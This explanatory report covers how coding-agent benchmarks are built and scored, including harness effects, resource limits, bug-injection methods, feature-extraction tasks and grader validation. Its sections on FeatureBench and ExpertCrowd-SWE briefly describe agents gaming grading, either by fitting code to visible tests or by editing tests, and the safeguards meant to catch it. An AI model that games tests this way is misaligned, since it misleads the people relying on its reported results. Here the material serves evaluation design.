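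A harness can also change how fast an agent works while barely affecting its score. Microsoft's *Bug Fixing* leaderboard covers repairs to the company's business software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.7% in Claude Code and 66.9% in GitHub Copilot, but took an average of 219 seconds in Claude Code and 478 seconds in Copilot.

Differences in speed explain much of one of the largest known score gaps between agent harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. Buchanan and colleagues then made the time limit 32 times as long. Most of the gap for GPT-5.4 disappeared and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points, which shows that Terminus 2 had mainly made these models slower.

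Improvements to a harness don't always carry over to other kinds of work. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to encourage a Codex-based agent to stop and report difficulties. When it stopped, a small program prompted it to continue. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unexplained rules, but the changes on Terminal-Bench were small and inconsistent.

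### Limits on memory, time, money and effort

A resource limit can determine which solutions are possible. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings. The strictest setting stopped any container that exceeded the recommended resources, even briefly. Technical failures ended 5.8% of attempts under that setting, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

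Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount did not clearly change the success rate, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit then raised the rate by almost 4 points, for a total gain of 6 points over the strictest setting, because the extra memory made new approaches possible. In a statistics task, some models began by installing several large packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the calculation with Python's built-in tools and needed much less. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use less memory. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

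Time limits affected more attempts. In Buchanan and colleagues' runs of version 2.1, over half of all failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. When they repaired tasks, they allowed at least 1.5 times as long as the reference solution and grader needed. This makes a task possible, but an agent that explores before it finds the answer may need much longer. The eight-hour limit in version 4.0 almost removes the problem for leading models.

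Generous limits make a run expensive, but a higher cost does not guarantee a higher score. On version 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost $9,600 and solved 12.4% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol used 1.5 billion tokens, cost about $600 and solved 58.2%.

Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason and how long they keep working. Cognition trained SWE-2 with the reward *R = S − λ_e C*, where *S* is 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise, *C* is the cost, and *λ_e* is the penalty for cost at effort level *e*. The model learns to spend less at effort levels with a larger penalty. On Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, SWE-2 took an average of 53 steps at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum.

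More effort usually gives an agent more chances to find and fix mistakes, but it can lower the score when a limit applies. An agent that reasons longer before each command runs fewer commands in the same time, and it may reach the cap on how much it can write. The Terminal-Bench team saw Claude Sonnet 5 reach both the time limit and the output cap on version 4.0, though this doesn't prove that a lower effort setting would have scored higher. Comparisons between models are also inconclusive. Yang and colleagues found that models that took more turns on ABC-Bench solved more tasks, while Shi and colleagues found that the strongest models used fewer tokens than weaker ones at every level of difficulty.

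Experiments that keep the model fixed are more useful. When Rodionov gave GPT-5.5 seven tutorial mazes before a test maze, it scored lower on the test at both effort settings he tried. In *Harness Pro*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models study an agent's past attempts and rewrite its harness to shorten tool outputs and match effort to the task. With GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, the rewritten harness scored 4.5 points higher than one from an earlier automatic method and cost 33.9% less per task.

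### What to publish with a score

GPT-5.5 has at least four scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark's leaderboard lists 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) also reports 88.0% from OpenAI and about 81% from Anthropic, which used mini-SWE-agent. All four could be correct, but readers can only interpret them if the evaluators publish the test conditions.

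The command that Terminal-Bench recommends for a run specifies the benchmark version, the container provider, the harness, the model, and five attempts per task. A full account of the run should also give the harness version, the effort setting, the limits on time and output, and the rules for internet access. For memory and processors, Anthropic recommends specifying both the amount guaranteed to each container and the limit at which the system stops it.

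Evaluators should also report any tasks they left out. OpenAI ran its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Evaluators should state the number of attempts too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

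Some conditions are beyond an evaluator's control. Epoch AI notes that some harnesses adjust the effort level themselves, in ways outsiders cannot see or correct. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they did not measure the effect. They advise readers to be sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

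## Debugging tasks: repairing faults in existing code

A debugging benchmark needs broken code and a reliable way to tell whether an agent has repaired it. Benchmark builders can find both in a project's history by going back to just before a programmer fixed a fault, as SWE-bench does, or they can break working code themselves.

### Turning a merged pull request into a task

On GitHub, a programmer who wants to change a project submits a pull request, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or refuse. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (the text might say "fixes #24") and that edited a test file, which left 11,407. They then processed each one as follows:

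1. Rewind the repository to the version the programmer started from. The fault is still there, so this becomes the starting state.
2. Copy the text of the issue into the instruction, leaving out any comment posted after the programmer began the fix, since it might give the answer away.
3. Split the programmer's edits by file name. Edits to test files become the hidden tests, and all other edits become the reference solution.
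4. Run the hidden tests, apply the reference solution and run them again, then use the two sets of results to sort the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

Jimenez and colleagues discarded a task if the software would not install or if no test changed from failing to passing. They also discarded it if the tests called a function that the reference solution had introduced, because an agent could not guess the function's name. They kept a fifth of the 11,407 candidates. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, and its reference solution changes about 15 lines.

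The harness scores an agent by running only the test files that the original programmer edited, so the agent can break code that other test files cover and still pass.

### A needless database query in Django

Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a framework for building websites. One Django task concerns the function that checks a visitor's username and password. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that the function searched the database even when it had received no username. The search could never succeed, because every Django user has a username. The function then ran the password hasher, a slow calculation that scrambles passwords, for no reason. This typically happens on sites with several ways to log in, when the visitor's details are meant for another one. Augustin proposed an early return:

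`if username is None or password is None: return`

The login fails with or without this line, so a test that checks only whether the visitor gets in would pass on both versions. A fail-to-pass test has to count the database queries and require zero when the username is missing. Augustin had noticed the problem while writing query-counting tests for another project.

Pass-to-pass tests check that a fix doesn't break the rest of the function. Here they should check that a correct password still works, that a wrong one doesn't, and that Django still runs the hasher when a visitor enters a username that doesn't exist. Django does this on purpose so that the reply takes about as long as it would for a real username, which makes it harder for an attacker to discover usernames by timing the replies. An agent that deleted this call to the hasher would remove the waste Augustin complained about but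 also the protection, and only a test that checks for the hasher would catch the mistake.

Because the issue includes the fix, an agent can solve this task with little diagnosis. Brand and Denain argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that suggested fixes are a normal part of bug reports and not a flaw in the benchmark. Still, a suggested fix makes a task a weaker test of finding the cause.

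### What share of the tasks are bug fixes

Django's maintainers filed Augustin's report under "Cleanup/optimization", so they did not classify even this example as a bug. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify each task from its issue and reference solution. The model labelled 75.5% of SWE-bench as bug fixes, 18.4% as feature requests and 5.1% as refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). In SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes made up 87.2%.

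The projects' own labels give a similar figure. Jimenez and colleagues counted 442 labels for bugs, 39 for regressions (faults in things that used to work) and 167 for features, so 74% of these labels indicate a fault. But another 1,641 labels, such as "help wanted", fit none of these categories.

Most of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified are small. The people who screened its tasks estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them within an hour. Brand and Denain attribute this partly to the selection rules, since merged pull requests that also change tests tend to fix small, isolated bugs.

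### Breaking working code on purpose

Mining history is slow because each task needs a suitable pull request and an environment in which old code still runs. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead sets up one working environment for each of 128 Python projects, then introduces faults and keeps every edit that makes at least one passing test fail. In the library program from earlier, the test for a book 40 days late would fail if the $5.00 limit were deleted. That test would become the fail-to-pass test, and the original code would be the reference solution.

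| Way of making the fault | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| A program makes random changes, such as deleting a loop | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |
| A program combines several of these faults | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |

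A language model then read the edit, one failing test and the test output, and wrote an issue for the fault. Yang and colleagues built the collection mainly to train models. It cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. Anyone who makes a benchmark this way must remove the failing tests from the agent's copy of the project, because the project already contained them.

Programmers rarely introduce bugs deliberately, so later methods try to imitate how real faults arise. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked an agent to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result whenever the agent accidentally broke an existing test. *SWE-Hub* (2026) has an agent alter code that other components depend on, so that the failure appears far from its cause. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, reversed 13,407 real bug fixes and used them to train a small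 model to turn correct code into faulty code. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model makes it without being told that it is creating a bug.

### Injected and real faults compared

In tests by Sonwane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70.8% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, 65.9% of those in SWE-smith, 54.6% of the bugs that an agent had inserted deliberately and 41.4% of the accidental ones. The researchers conclude that accidental bugs are the hardest, but GPT-4o repaired more of the accidental bugs (18.5%) than of the deliberate ones (13.4%). The accidental bugs may also be hard largely because of the size of the edits that caused them, which touched 4.2 files on average and added a net 416 lines, compared with 1.2 files and under 6 lines for the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

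Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison in October 2026 by injecting faults into the same files that the SWE-bench Verified tasks came from. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved in the same harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash created the faults in the second, third and fourth rows.

| Source of the fault | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
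| Real (SWE-bench Verified) | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| Model inserts a bug | 79.9 | 35.8 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Model rewrites a function | 67.8 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| Accident while adding a feature | 58.6 | 37.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

Every model scored highest on the real faults. The accidental bugs were again not the hardest, since three of the four models scored lower on rewritten functions. That row probably covers few tasks, because all four of its scores are multiples of 1/29.

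Agents' higher scores on real faults than on injected ones don't prove that real bugs are easier to repair. The fixes for SWE-bench Verified have been public for years, so models may have been trained on them, whereas the injected faults are new. Some injected tasks may also be unfairly hard, because the model that writes the issue is given only one failing test, while the agent has to make all the failing tests pass, including any that check behaviour that isn't described in the issue.

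The variety of faults is easier to compare. Sonwane and colleagues found that SWE-smith's faults were concentrated in logic and conditions, while their own accidental bugs had a mix of types close to that of real bugs. Chen and colleagues measured variety within a single file using entropy, *H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k*, where *p_k* is the share of the file's faults of type *k*. Two equally common types give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. After 200 attempts per file, SWE-at-Scale averaged 2.06 bits, compared with 1.22 for a general model prompted to insert bugs. Of SWE-at-Scale's edits, 88% were distinct, compared with 62% of the prompted model's.

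Chen and colleagues also had three software engineers compare injected faults with real ones and choose which they would be more likely to encounter at work. The engineers chose the injected SWE-at-Scale+ fault 61.2% of the time. They would choose a perfect imitation about 50% of the time, so this result reflects their idea of a typical bug as much as the realism of the faults.

### Reproducing, locating, repairing and checking

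To debug a program, an agent has to reproduce the fault, find its cause, change the code and confirm that the change worked. The success rate depends on all four skills, so a failed task doesn't show which one the agent lacked.

*SWT-Bench* (2024) tests only whether an agent can reproduce a fault. The agent receives an issue and the faulty code, and writes a test instead of a repair. It gets credit if the test fails on the faulty code and passes once the harness applies the reference solution. For the library program, a good test would check that the fee is zero for a book returned three days early. A test that expected the wrong fee would fail both times and get no credit. Because the harness uses only one correct repair, a test could get credit and still reject other correct repairs.

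Such tests also help agents check their work. In SWT-Bench, keeping only the repairs that made an agent's own failing test pass doubled the share that were correct. But this filter also discards correct repairs when the agent's test is wrong.

*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) extends the task to 1,963 issues in eight languages. It started with 2,132 issues but dropped 169 because the project's own tests did not reliably reproduce the fault. Reproduction is hard to separate fully from the other skills. For example, the agent in *ReProAgent* (2026) locates the bug and analyses its cause before it plans a test.

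Early experiments by Jimenez and colleagues show how much locating the fault matters. Claude 2 got its score of 1.96% when a search routine chose which files it saw. With room for 27,000 tokens, the routine missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the reference solution edits, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code in those files except for the lines around each edit. Showing it the right place therefore tripled its score at most, and it still failed to repair most of the faults. Later agents can search for themselves, so Rashid and colleagues report both whether an agent's repair passes the tests and how well the agent finds the right files, functions and classes.

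An issue normally describes the fault to the agent. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) instead provides a web application and an open-ended request to look for problems in a named area. The 200 tasks come from 200 real applications, and their bugs are hard to find but obvious once seen. One bug appears only after nine steps across two user accounts. After the repair, a second agent uses the application in a browser to check its behaviour.

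### Does a debugger help?

Programmers often investigate faults with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so they can inspect its values. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gave agents access to pdb, the standard debugger for Python. In the paper's example, a program crashes because it tries to look up a column called "Price" in a table of Titanic passengers. The agent pauses the program just before the crash, prints the column names, finds that the column is called "prix" and corrects the line.

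Debug-gym compares three agents. The first can only read, edit and run code, the second can also use pdb, the Python debugger, and the third gets pdb after five failed edits. Each agent is limited to 50 steps and 10 edits. The tasks are 133 short exercises, 10 small programs with faults that suit a debugger, and a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, excluding two tasks whose tests already passed. Agents can read the tests by default, as a programmer could, so their scores are not comparable with ordinary SWE-bench scores.

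The design of the debugger affects how useful it is. In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 55.8% of SWE-bench Verified with pdb and 63.8% with a debugging interface designed for agents. With pdb, it spent many steps moving through programs line by line, using the command for this about 10 times per task where it tried debugging.

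A debugger may add little for an agent that can already run any command. *Pdb or Not to Be* (November 2026) compares an agent that debugs from an ordinary command line with one that uses the debugger pdb, giving both the same model, prompts and budget. For both models tested, running the command-line agent twice solved more tasks in total than running each agent once, even though the pdb agent seemed to solve tasks that the other missed in single runs.

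Chance explains the misleading first impression. If both agents solve a task half of the time, there is a 25% chance that only the pdb agent succeeds when each runs once. The pdb agent then looks better at that task, although a second run of the command-line agent would be just as likely to solve it as a second run of the pdb agent. Giving the agent both tools also brought no apparent benefit.

### New issues and other languages

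A fixed set of public issues becomes less useful as models train on the fixes. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects new issues automatically and marks a result as possibly contaminated if the model was released after the issue appeared. It also runs every model in the same simple harness. SWE-bench-Live is also updated regularly and has about 1,500 tasks from 164 projects, according to Sonwane and colleagues. Because these sets change, a model tested in March and another tested in September may face different tasks, and a higher score could mean an easier batch. Evaluators have to run both models on the same batch to compare them.

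Automatic collection has also made these sets much larger. *SWE-rebench V2*, released in February 2026, has 32,079 tasks based on issues from 3,617 projects in 20 languages, and more than 120,000 others based on pull requests alone. But its pipeline filters tasks without the human screening that SWE-bench Verified received.

Smaller sets in other languages rely more on human review. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, with difficulty levels based on how long people estimated each repair would take. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Yang and colleagues introduced alongside SWE-smith, has 300 tasks in nine languages. A single language may have few tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) counts only 43 Rust tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual and 239 in Multi-SWE-bench.

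The size of the repairs can also vary by language. In SWE-PolyBench, which has 2,110 tasks in four languages, the reference solutions edit an average of 3.6 files for Java and 2.0 for Python. A lower score in Java could therefore be due to larger repairs rather than the model's weaker knowledge of the language.

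## Extension tasks: adding features to existing code

In an extension task, the agent must add a new feature and, as in a repair, avoid breaking existing code. A hidden test for a bug fix can usually call a function that already exists and check the result, but a test for a new feature has nothing to call until the agent writes the feature, and there are often several good ways to design it.

### A worked example: library fees in euros

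Suppose the library from the earlier example wants its fee report in euros as well as dollars. Its program has a function, `fee_report(loans)`, that returns the total fees in cents. At 0.93 euros to the dollar, a total of 100 cents should become 93 euro cents. Three agents write programs that get this right:

- The first adds an optional setting to the existing function, so the call becomes `fee_report(loans, currency="EUR")`.
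- The second writes a separate function, `fee_report_in_euros(loans)`.
- The third has the program read the currency from a settings file.

The benchmark's builder wrote the hidden test before seeing any of these programs. The test calls `fee_report(loans, currency="EUR")` and checks that the result is 93. The first program passes, but the other two stop with an error because their versions of `fee_report` don't accept a `currency` argument.

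The builder can prevent this by stating the function's name, file, inputs and output in the instruction. Here the interface would be `fee_report(loans, currency="USD")`, returning a total in cents of the chosen currency. Every agent then has the details of the function the test will call, and the grading can be automatic.

But with the interface stated, the agent no longer decides where the currency setting belongs. The stated interface also helps protect existing code. Because the currency defaults to dollars, every older call to `fee_report(loans)` still works. Without it, an agent might have made the currency required and broken all those calls, and the benchmark can no longer detect that weakness.

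An interface can also leave some behaviour undefined. For example, three fees of 20 cents come to 57 euro cents if the program converts and rounds each fee before adding them, but 56 if it adds them first. A test is fair only if the instruction specifies which result is right or the test accepts both.

SWE-bench's filters were meant to remove tasks whose tests relied on names the agent couldn't know, but they missed some. In one example from OpenAI, a user asks that an existing diagram tool show Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions, so a valid solution that doesn't define a function with that name fails before any test runs. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests that required such details.

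### FeatureBench: taking a feature out and asking for it back

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues state the interface in every task of *FeatureBench*, which they released in February 2026. They wanted whole features, which programmers often build over several pull requests, so they worked backwards from finished software. For each of 24 Python projects, a person spends about three minutes writing installation commands. The rest is automatic:

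1. Run the project's test files and choose one that passes, which will supply the fail-to-pass tests. Choose up to five others, covering different features, as pass-to-pass tests.
2. Record every function that runs during these tests, and build a graph of which functions depend on which.
3. Ask a language model which of the functions imported by the chosen test file are the feature under test and which are only helpers.
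4. Start from the feature's functions and follow the graph outwards, removing each function unless a pass-to-pass test also used it.
5. Confirm that the reduced program passes the pass-to-pass tests and fails the chosen ones, and that it passes everything once the removed code is back.

If the library program already had a euro report, the test for that report would use the currency converter and the fee calculator. The method would remove the converter but keep the calculator, because the tests for ordinary fees also use it. The removed code becomes the reference solution.

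The language model in step 3 agreed with human experts on 91.7% of 605 imports. But as in SWE-bench, an agent can break a feature that the few pass-to-pass test files don't cover and still pass.

In one task, the agent must restore layer normalisation, a calculation that rescales numbers inside a neural network, to the Liger-Kernel library. The instruction describes the calculation, gives the path and exact form of the function, and states that a wrong name may result in a score of zero. Instructions for the extension tasks average 4,818 words, compared with 195 in SWE-bench, and the reference solutions average 790 lines across about 16 files.

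This is still easier than real design work in one respect, because the surrounding code was written with the missing feature in place and so contains clues to how the feature should fit. Each task also asks for only one feature, while *FeatureArc* asks for a series of them.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the 200 *FeatureBench* tasks in Claude Code, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.1-Codex had the best result, 12.5%. Both *FeatureBench* scores include tasks in which the agent builds the feature without the repository. On the extension tasks alone, Claude solved 11.4% and GPT-5.1-Codex 13.9%. According to the project page, Claude Code may have passed some of the work to smaller models, but Claude did no better in the OpenHands harness, where it scored 10.5%.

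Claude's programs passed 43.3% of the fail-to-pass tests on average, so many were partly right. Some of those passes may have required no work, because an example settings file in the paper allows up to 30% of the chosen tests to keep passing after the feature is removed. The most common error in Claude's failed attempts was using a name that the program had never defined. Zhou and colleagues found that models often edited one file without making the matching changes in others, and guessed how a component worked instead of opening its file.

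On the Lite set of 30 randomly chosen tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex's score fell from 20.0% to 16.7% without the interface, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 10.0% to 3.3%. These drops amount to one task and two tasks, so they are weak evidence that the interface matters. Showing the agents the hidden tests had a much larger effect, raising the scores to 63.3% and 60.0%. The agents could then check their work against the exact requirements or write code just to fit the tests.

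Newer models score higher. The *FeatureBench* README lists results from May 2026 for the Lite set, where Claude Opus 4.7 solved 46.7%, GPT-5.5 26.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 20%. The Lite set seems easier than the full set, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high on it. In *CodeSpec*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all 200 tasks in the full set, using five harnesses. The model solved 18 to 28 tasks (9% to 14%), depending on the harness. It did best with their own harness, which turns each part of the request into checks that the agent can run as it works.

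### ExpertCrowd-SWE: short requests from engineers

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses new requests written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal for code they knew well. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 100 tasks across 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. ExpertCrowd-SWE provides about one word of instruction for every three lines of the solution, compared with about six words per line in FeatureBench.

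Each engineer first submitted a draft with the exact version of the project, the request and a grading plan. Reviewers rejected drafts that told the agent how to write the code. After approval, the engineer wrote the reference solution. Neither the idea nor the solution involved AI help. An agent may have to discover a project's unwritten conventions by reading its code, but a task can't depend on facts that appear nowhere. Many requests combine two kinds of work, such as a migration that must stay compatible with older versions, so the set includes more than pure feature work.

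The graders avoid most of the naming problem by testing through interfaces the project already offers its users. They might add a job to a queue and remove it again, or store a document and read it back. The agent can then organise the project's internal code as it likes. In the library program, a request to halve children's fees would need no new interface if each loan already recorded the borrower's age. A euro report would still need a new interface, because there must be an agreed way to request euros.

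Each grader has a median of 10 criteria, with weights that add up to 1. If *c_i* is the score on criterion *i*, between 0 and 1, and *w_i* is its weight, the agent earns

*score = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + … + w_nc_n*

The engineer can mark essential criteria as blockers. Failing one caps the score, so with a cap of 0.60, work that would have earned 0.85 gets 0.60. In Cognition's FrontierCode, failing a blocker means a score of zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Fourteen tasks also have gates, conditions that carry no weight but reduce the score to zero if the agent violates them. One is that the agent must not change the project's own tests.

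### Checking the grader before any agent runs

The software that builds each task runs the grader on three versions of the project. The reference solution must score 1 and pass every criterion. The untouched project and a version with only a comment added must both score 0 and fail every criterion. If any of the three gets the wrong score, the build fails.

Thirty-five of the tasks include an alternative correct solution that the grader must accept, to catch graders that accept only the reference solution's design. Thirty include an invalid workaround that the grader must reject, such as a change that edits the tests or handles only the inputs they use. Forty-two include lazy or empty control patches that must score low. The 65 tasks without an alternative correct solution rely more on human judgement. A senior engineer reviewed every task, along with attempts by leading models.

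Because the untouched project must fail every criterion, a test of existing behaviour, which the untouched project passes, can't be a criterion by itself. The engineer has to make it a gate or combine it with a test of the new behaviour. Only 14 tasks have gates, so protection for existing features in the other 86 depends on how well the engineers combined the two kinds of test.

### Partial credit and complete solutions

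Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task in October 2026. The table gives each model's average score, the share of attempts that earned full credit, and the median number of steps.

| Model | Average score (%) | Full credit (%) | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 26.6 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 23.4 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 8.6 | 127 |
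| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 3.8 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 1.0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 3.0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 1.0 | 73 |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed about a quarter of the requests, which is the figure to compare with a success rate such as FeatureBench's 11.0%. Its average score, about two thirds, is higher because it includes partial credit. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks for being hard for current models, so neither the average score nor the completion rate estimates how often an agent would succeed on ordinary requests.

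The gap between the top two models could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points in GPT-6 Astra's favour to 9.7 in Claude's. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It earned full credit on all five attempts at 15 tasks, while Claude did so on 9. Claude earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra.

Rerunning unfinished attempts also helped Claude. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Scoring Claude's 27 discarded attempts as zero would lower its average to roughly 64%, about level with GPT-6 Astra.

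Blockers capped the scores of 7.8% of all attempts, and gates reduced the scores of 2.3% to zero. On a request about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a job queue, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every attempt, while the much lower-ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

### Real-SWE: licensed company code

The projects in ExpertCrowd-SWE are nearly all public, so models have probably trained on their code even though the requests are new. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, built on private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Specific Labs ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on every task, for 640 attempts in all. The success rate was 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, 33.8% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and 31.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI.

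The benchmark has ten tasks, so a task that an agent solves every time adds 10 points to its score, twice the gap between first and second place. Fable 5.1 ranks ahead of GPT-6 Astra here, but GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The private code, the different harnesses or the choice of ten tasks could explain the reversal.

In one task, the agent must repair a billing service that has been issuing invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The instruction names no functions or files, but it gives the addresses of the tax services and a ledger. The work can therefore be judged by the invoices and tax filings, however the code is written.

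A separate benchmark with almost the same name, *RealSWE* (2026), is instead designed to match the length of real instructions. Its 381 tasks, 189 of them feature requests, have descriptions averaging 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 average in a collection of real coding sessions.

### Writing the tests after the agent has finished

Tests written in advance tend to favour the design their author had in mind. *Position* (2026) criticises current benchmarks for penalising equally valid alternatives in this way. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some of the tests are written after the agent's design is known. Its 100 tasks are based on real pull requests and include repairs as well as features.

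In one task, the agent has to extend Harbor, the framework for running benchmarks, to support tasks with several steps. The original implementation looked for a folder named `steps`, but `phases` would have worked just as well, so the instruction lets the agent choose the name. The interface for single-step tasks already exists, so ordinary tests written in advance check that those tasks still run.

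For the new behaviour, an expert writes a recipe that lists what to check without requiring particular names. A second AI agent reads the finished code and turns the recipe into tests that fit that code. Another model reviews the tests, which then run like any others. In the library example, the second agent could find and test either `fee_report_in_euros` or the settings file, so all three programs would pass.

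Snorkel AI allows these tests to check only the behaviour described in the instruction, patterns in the existing code that affect how it works, and good practice with no defensible alternative. A test could therefore fail a feature for adding its own login system when the project already has one, but not for using an unexpected folder name.

This method costs more than running fixed tests, and its result can vary from one grading to the next. To check its reliability, Snorkel AI repeatedly runs the test-writing agent on the reference solution, which must pass, and on an empty one, which must fail. These checks don't establish that the agent writes fair tests for a good solution whose design is very different from the reference.

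Snorkel AI also made a guided version of each task, which explains much more about how to solve it. As of July 2026, no agent had met the full standard for correctness and code quality on about half of the ordinary tasks. Agents solved all but about five of the 100 guided versions.

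## Creation tasks: building a program from an empty workspace

In a creation task, the agent starts with no code, so the instruction has to describe a whole program. Benchmark builders either write a requirements document listing what the program should do, or give the agent a finished program and ask for another that behaves the same way.

A requirements document is closer to what a customer might send a programmer, but it usually leaves something out. A description of the library's fee calculator might give the 20-cent rate and the $5.00 limit but omit what the program should print if a librarian types "three" instead of 3. A hidden test for a particular error message would then be unfair. An agent that has a finished fee calculator can type "three" and see what it prints. The finished program also makes grading easy, because the benchmark's builder can run it on any input and record the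 right answer.

Reimplementation, or copying an existing program's behaviour, has drawbacks as a test. The agent never has to decide what the software should do, which is a large part of designing something new. The method works best for programs that take typed commands and print text, since a grader can compare text exactly. Most suitable programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training.

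### ProgramBench: copying a program without its source code

The 200 tasks in ProgramBench range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the interpreter for the programming language PHP. The median original has 8,635 lines of code, the shortest has 212 and the longest 2.7 million. Yang and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each open-source project into a task:

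1. Compile the source code into an executable, the file that the computer runs.
2. Write tests by running the executable on many inputs and recording what it prints, the exit code it returns and the files it creates.
3. Remove the source code and the tests, and keep the documentation for users.
4. Copy the executable into a fresh container, with permissions that let an agent run the file but not read it.

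The agent under test works without internet access. It queries the executable, writes its copy in any language it likes, and submits the source code with a script that builds it. The hidden tests then run the copy. There are 248,853 of them, with a median of 770 per task. If *B(x)* is what the original does with input *x*, and *C(x)* is what the copy does, then over *N* tests

*test pass rate = (number of tests where C(x) = B(x)) / N × 100%*

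Suppose the original is the library's fee calculator, which charges 20 cents a day up to a limit of $5.00, but its documentation mentions only the daily rate. An agent that tries only books 1 to 10 days late won't discover the limit. Its copy will then charge too much for any book more than 25 days late, and fail every hidden test of such a book. To find the limit, the agent has to think of trying a larger number of days.

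The tests can check only the behaviour that the test-writing agent tried to trigger. In a sample of 100 projects, they ran an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original code, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original program did not pass every time, or that a dummy program could pass.

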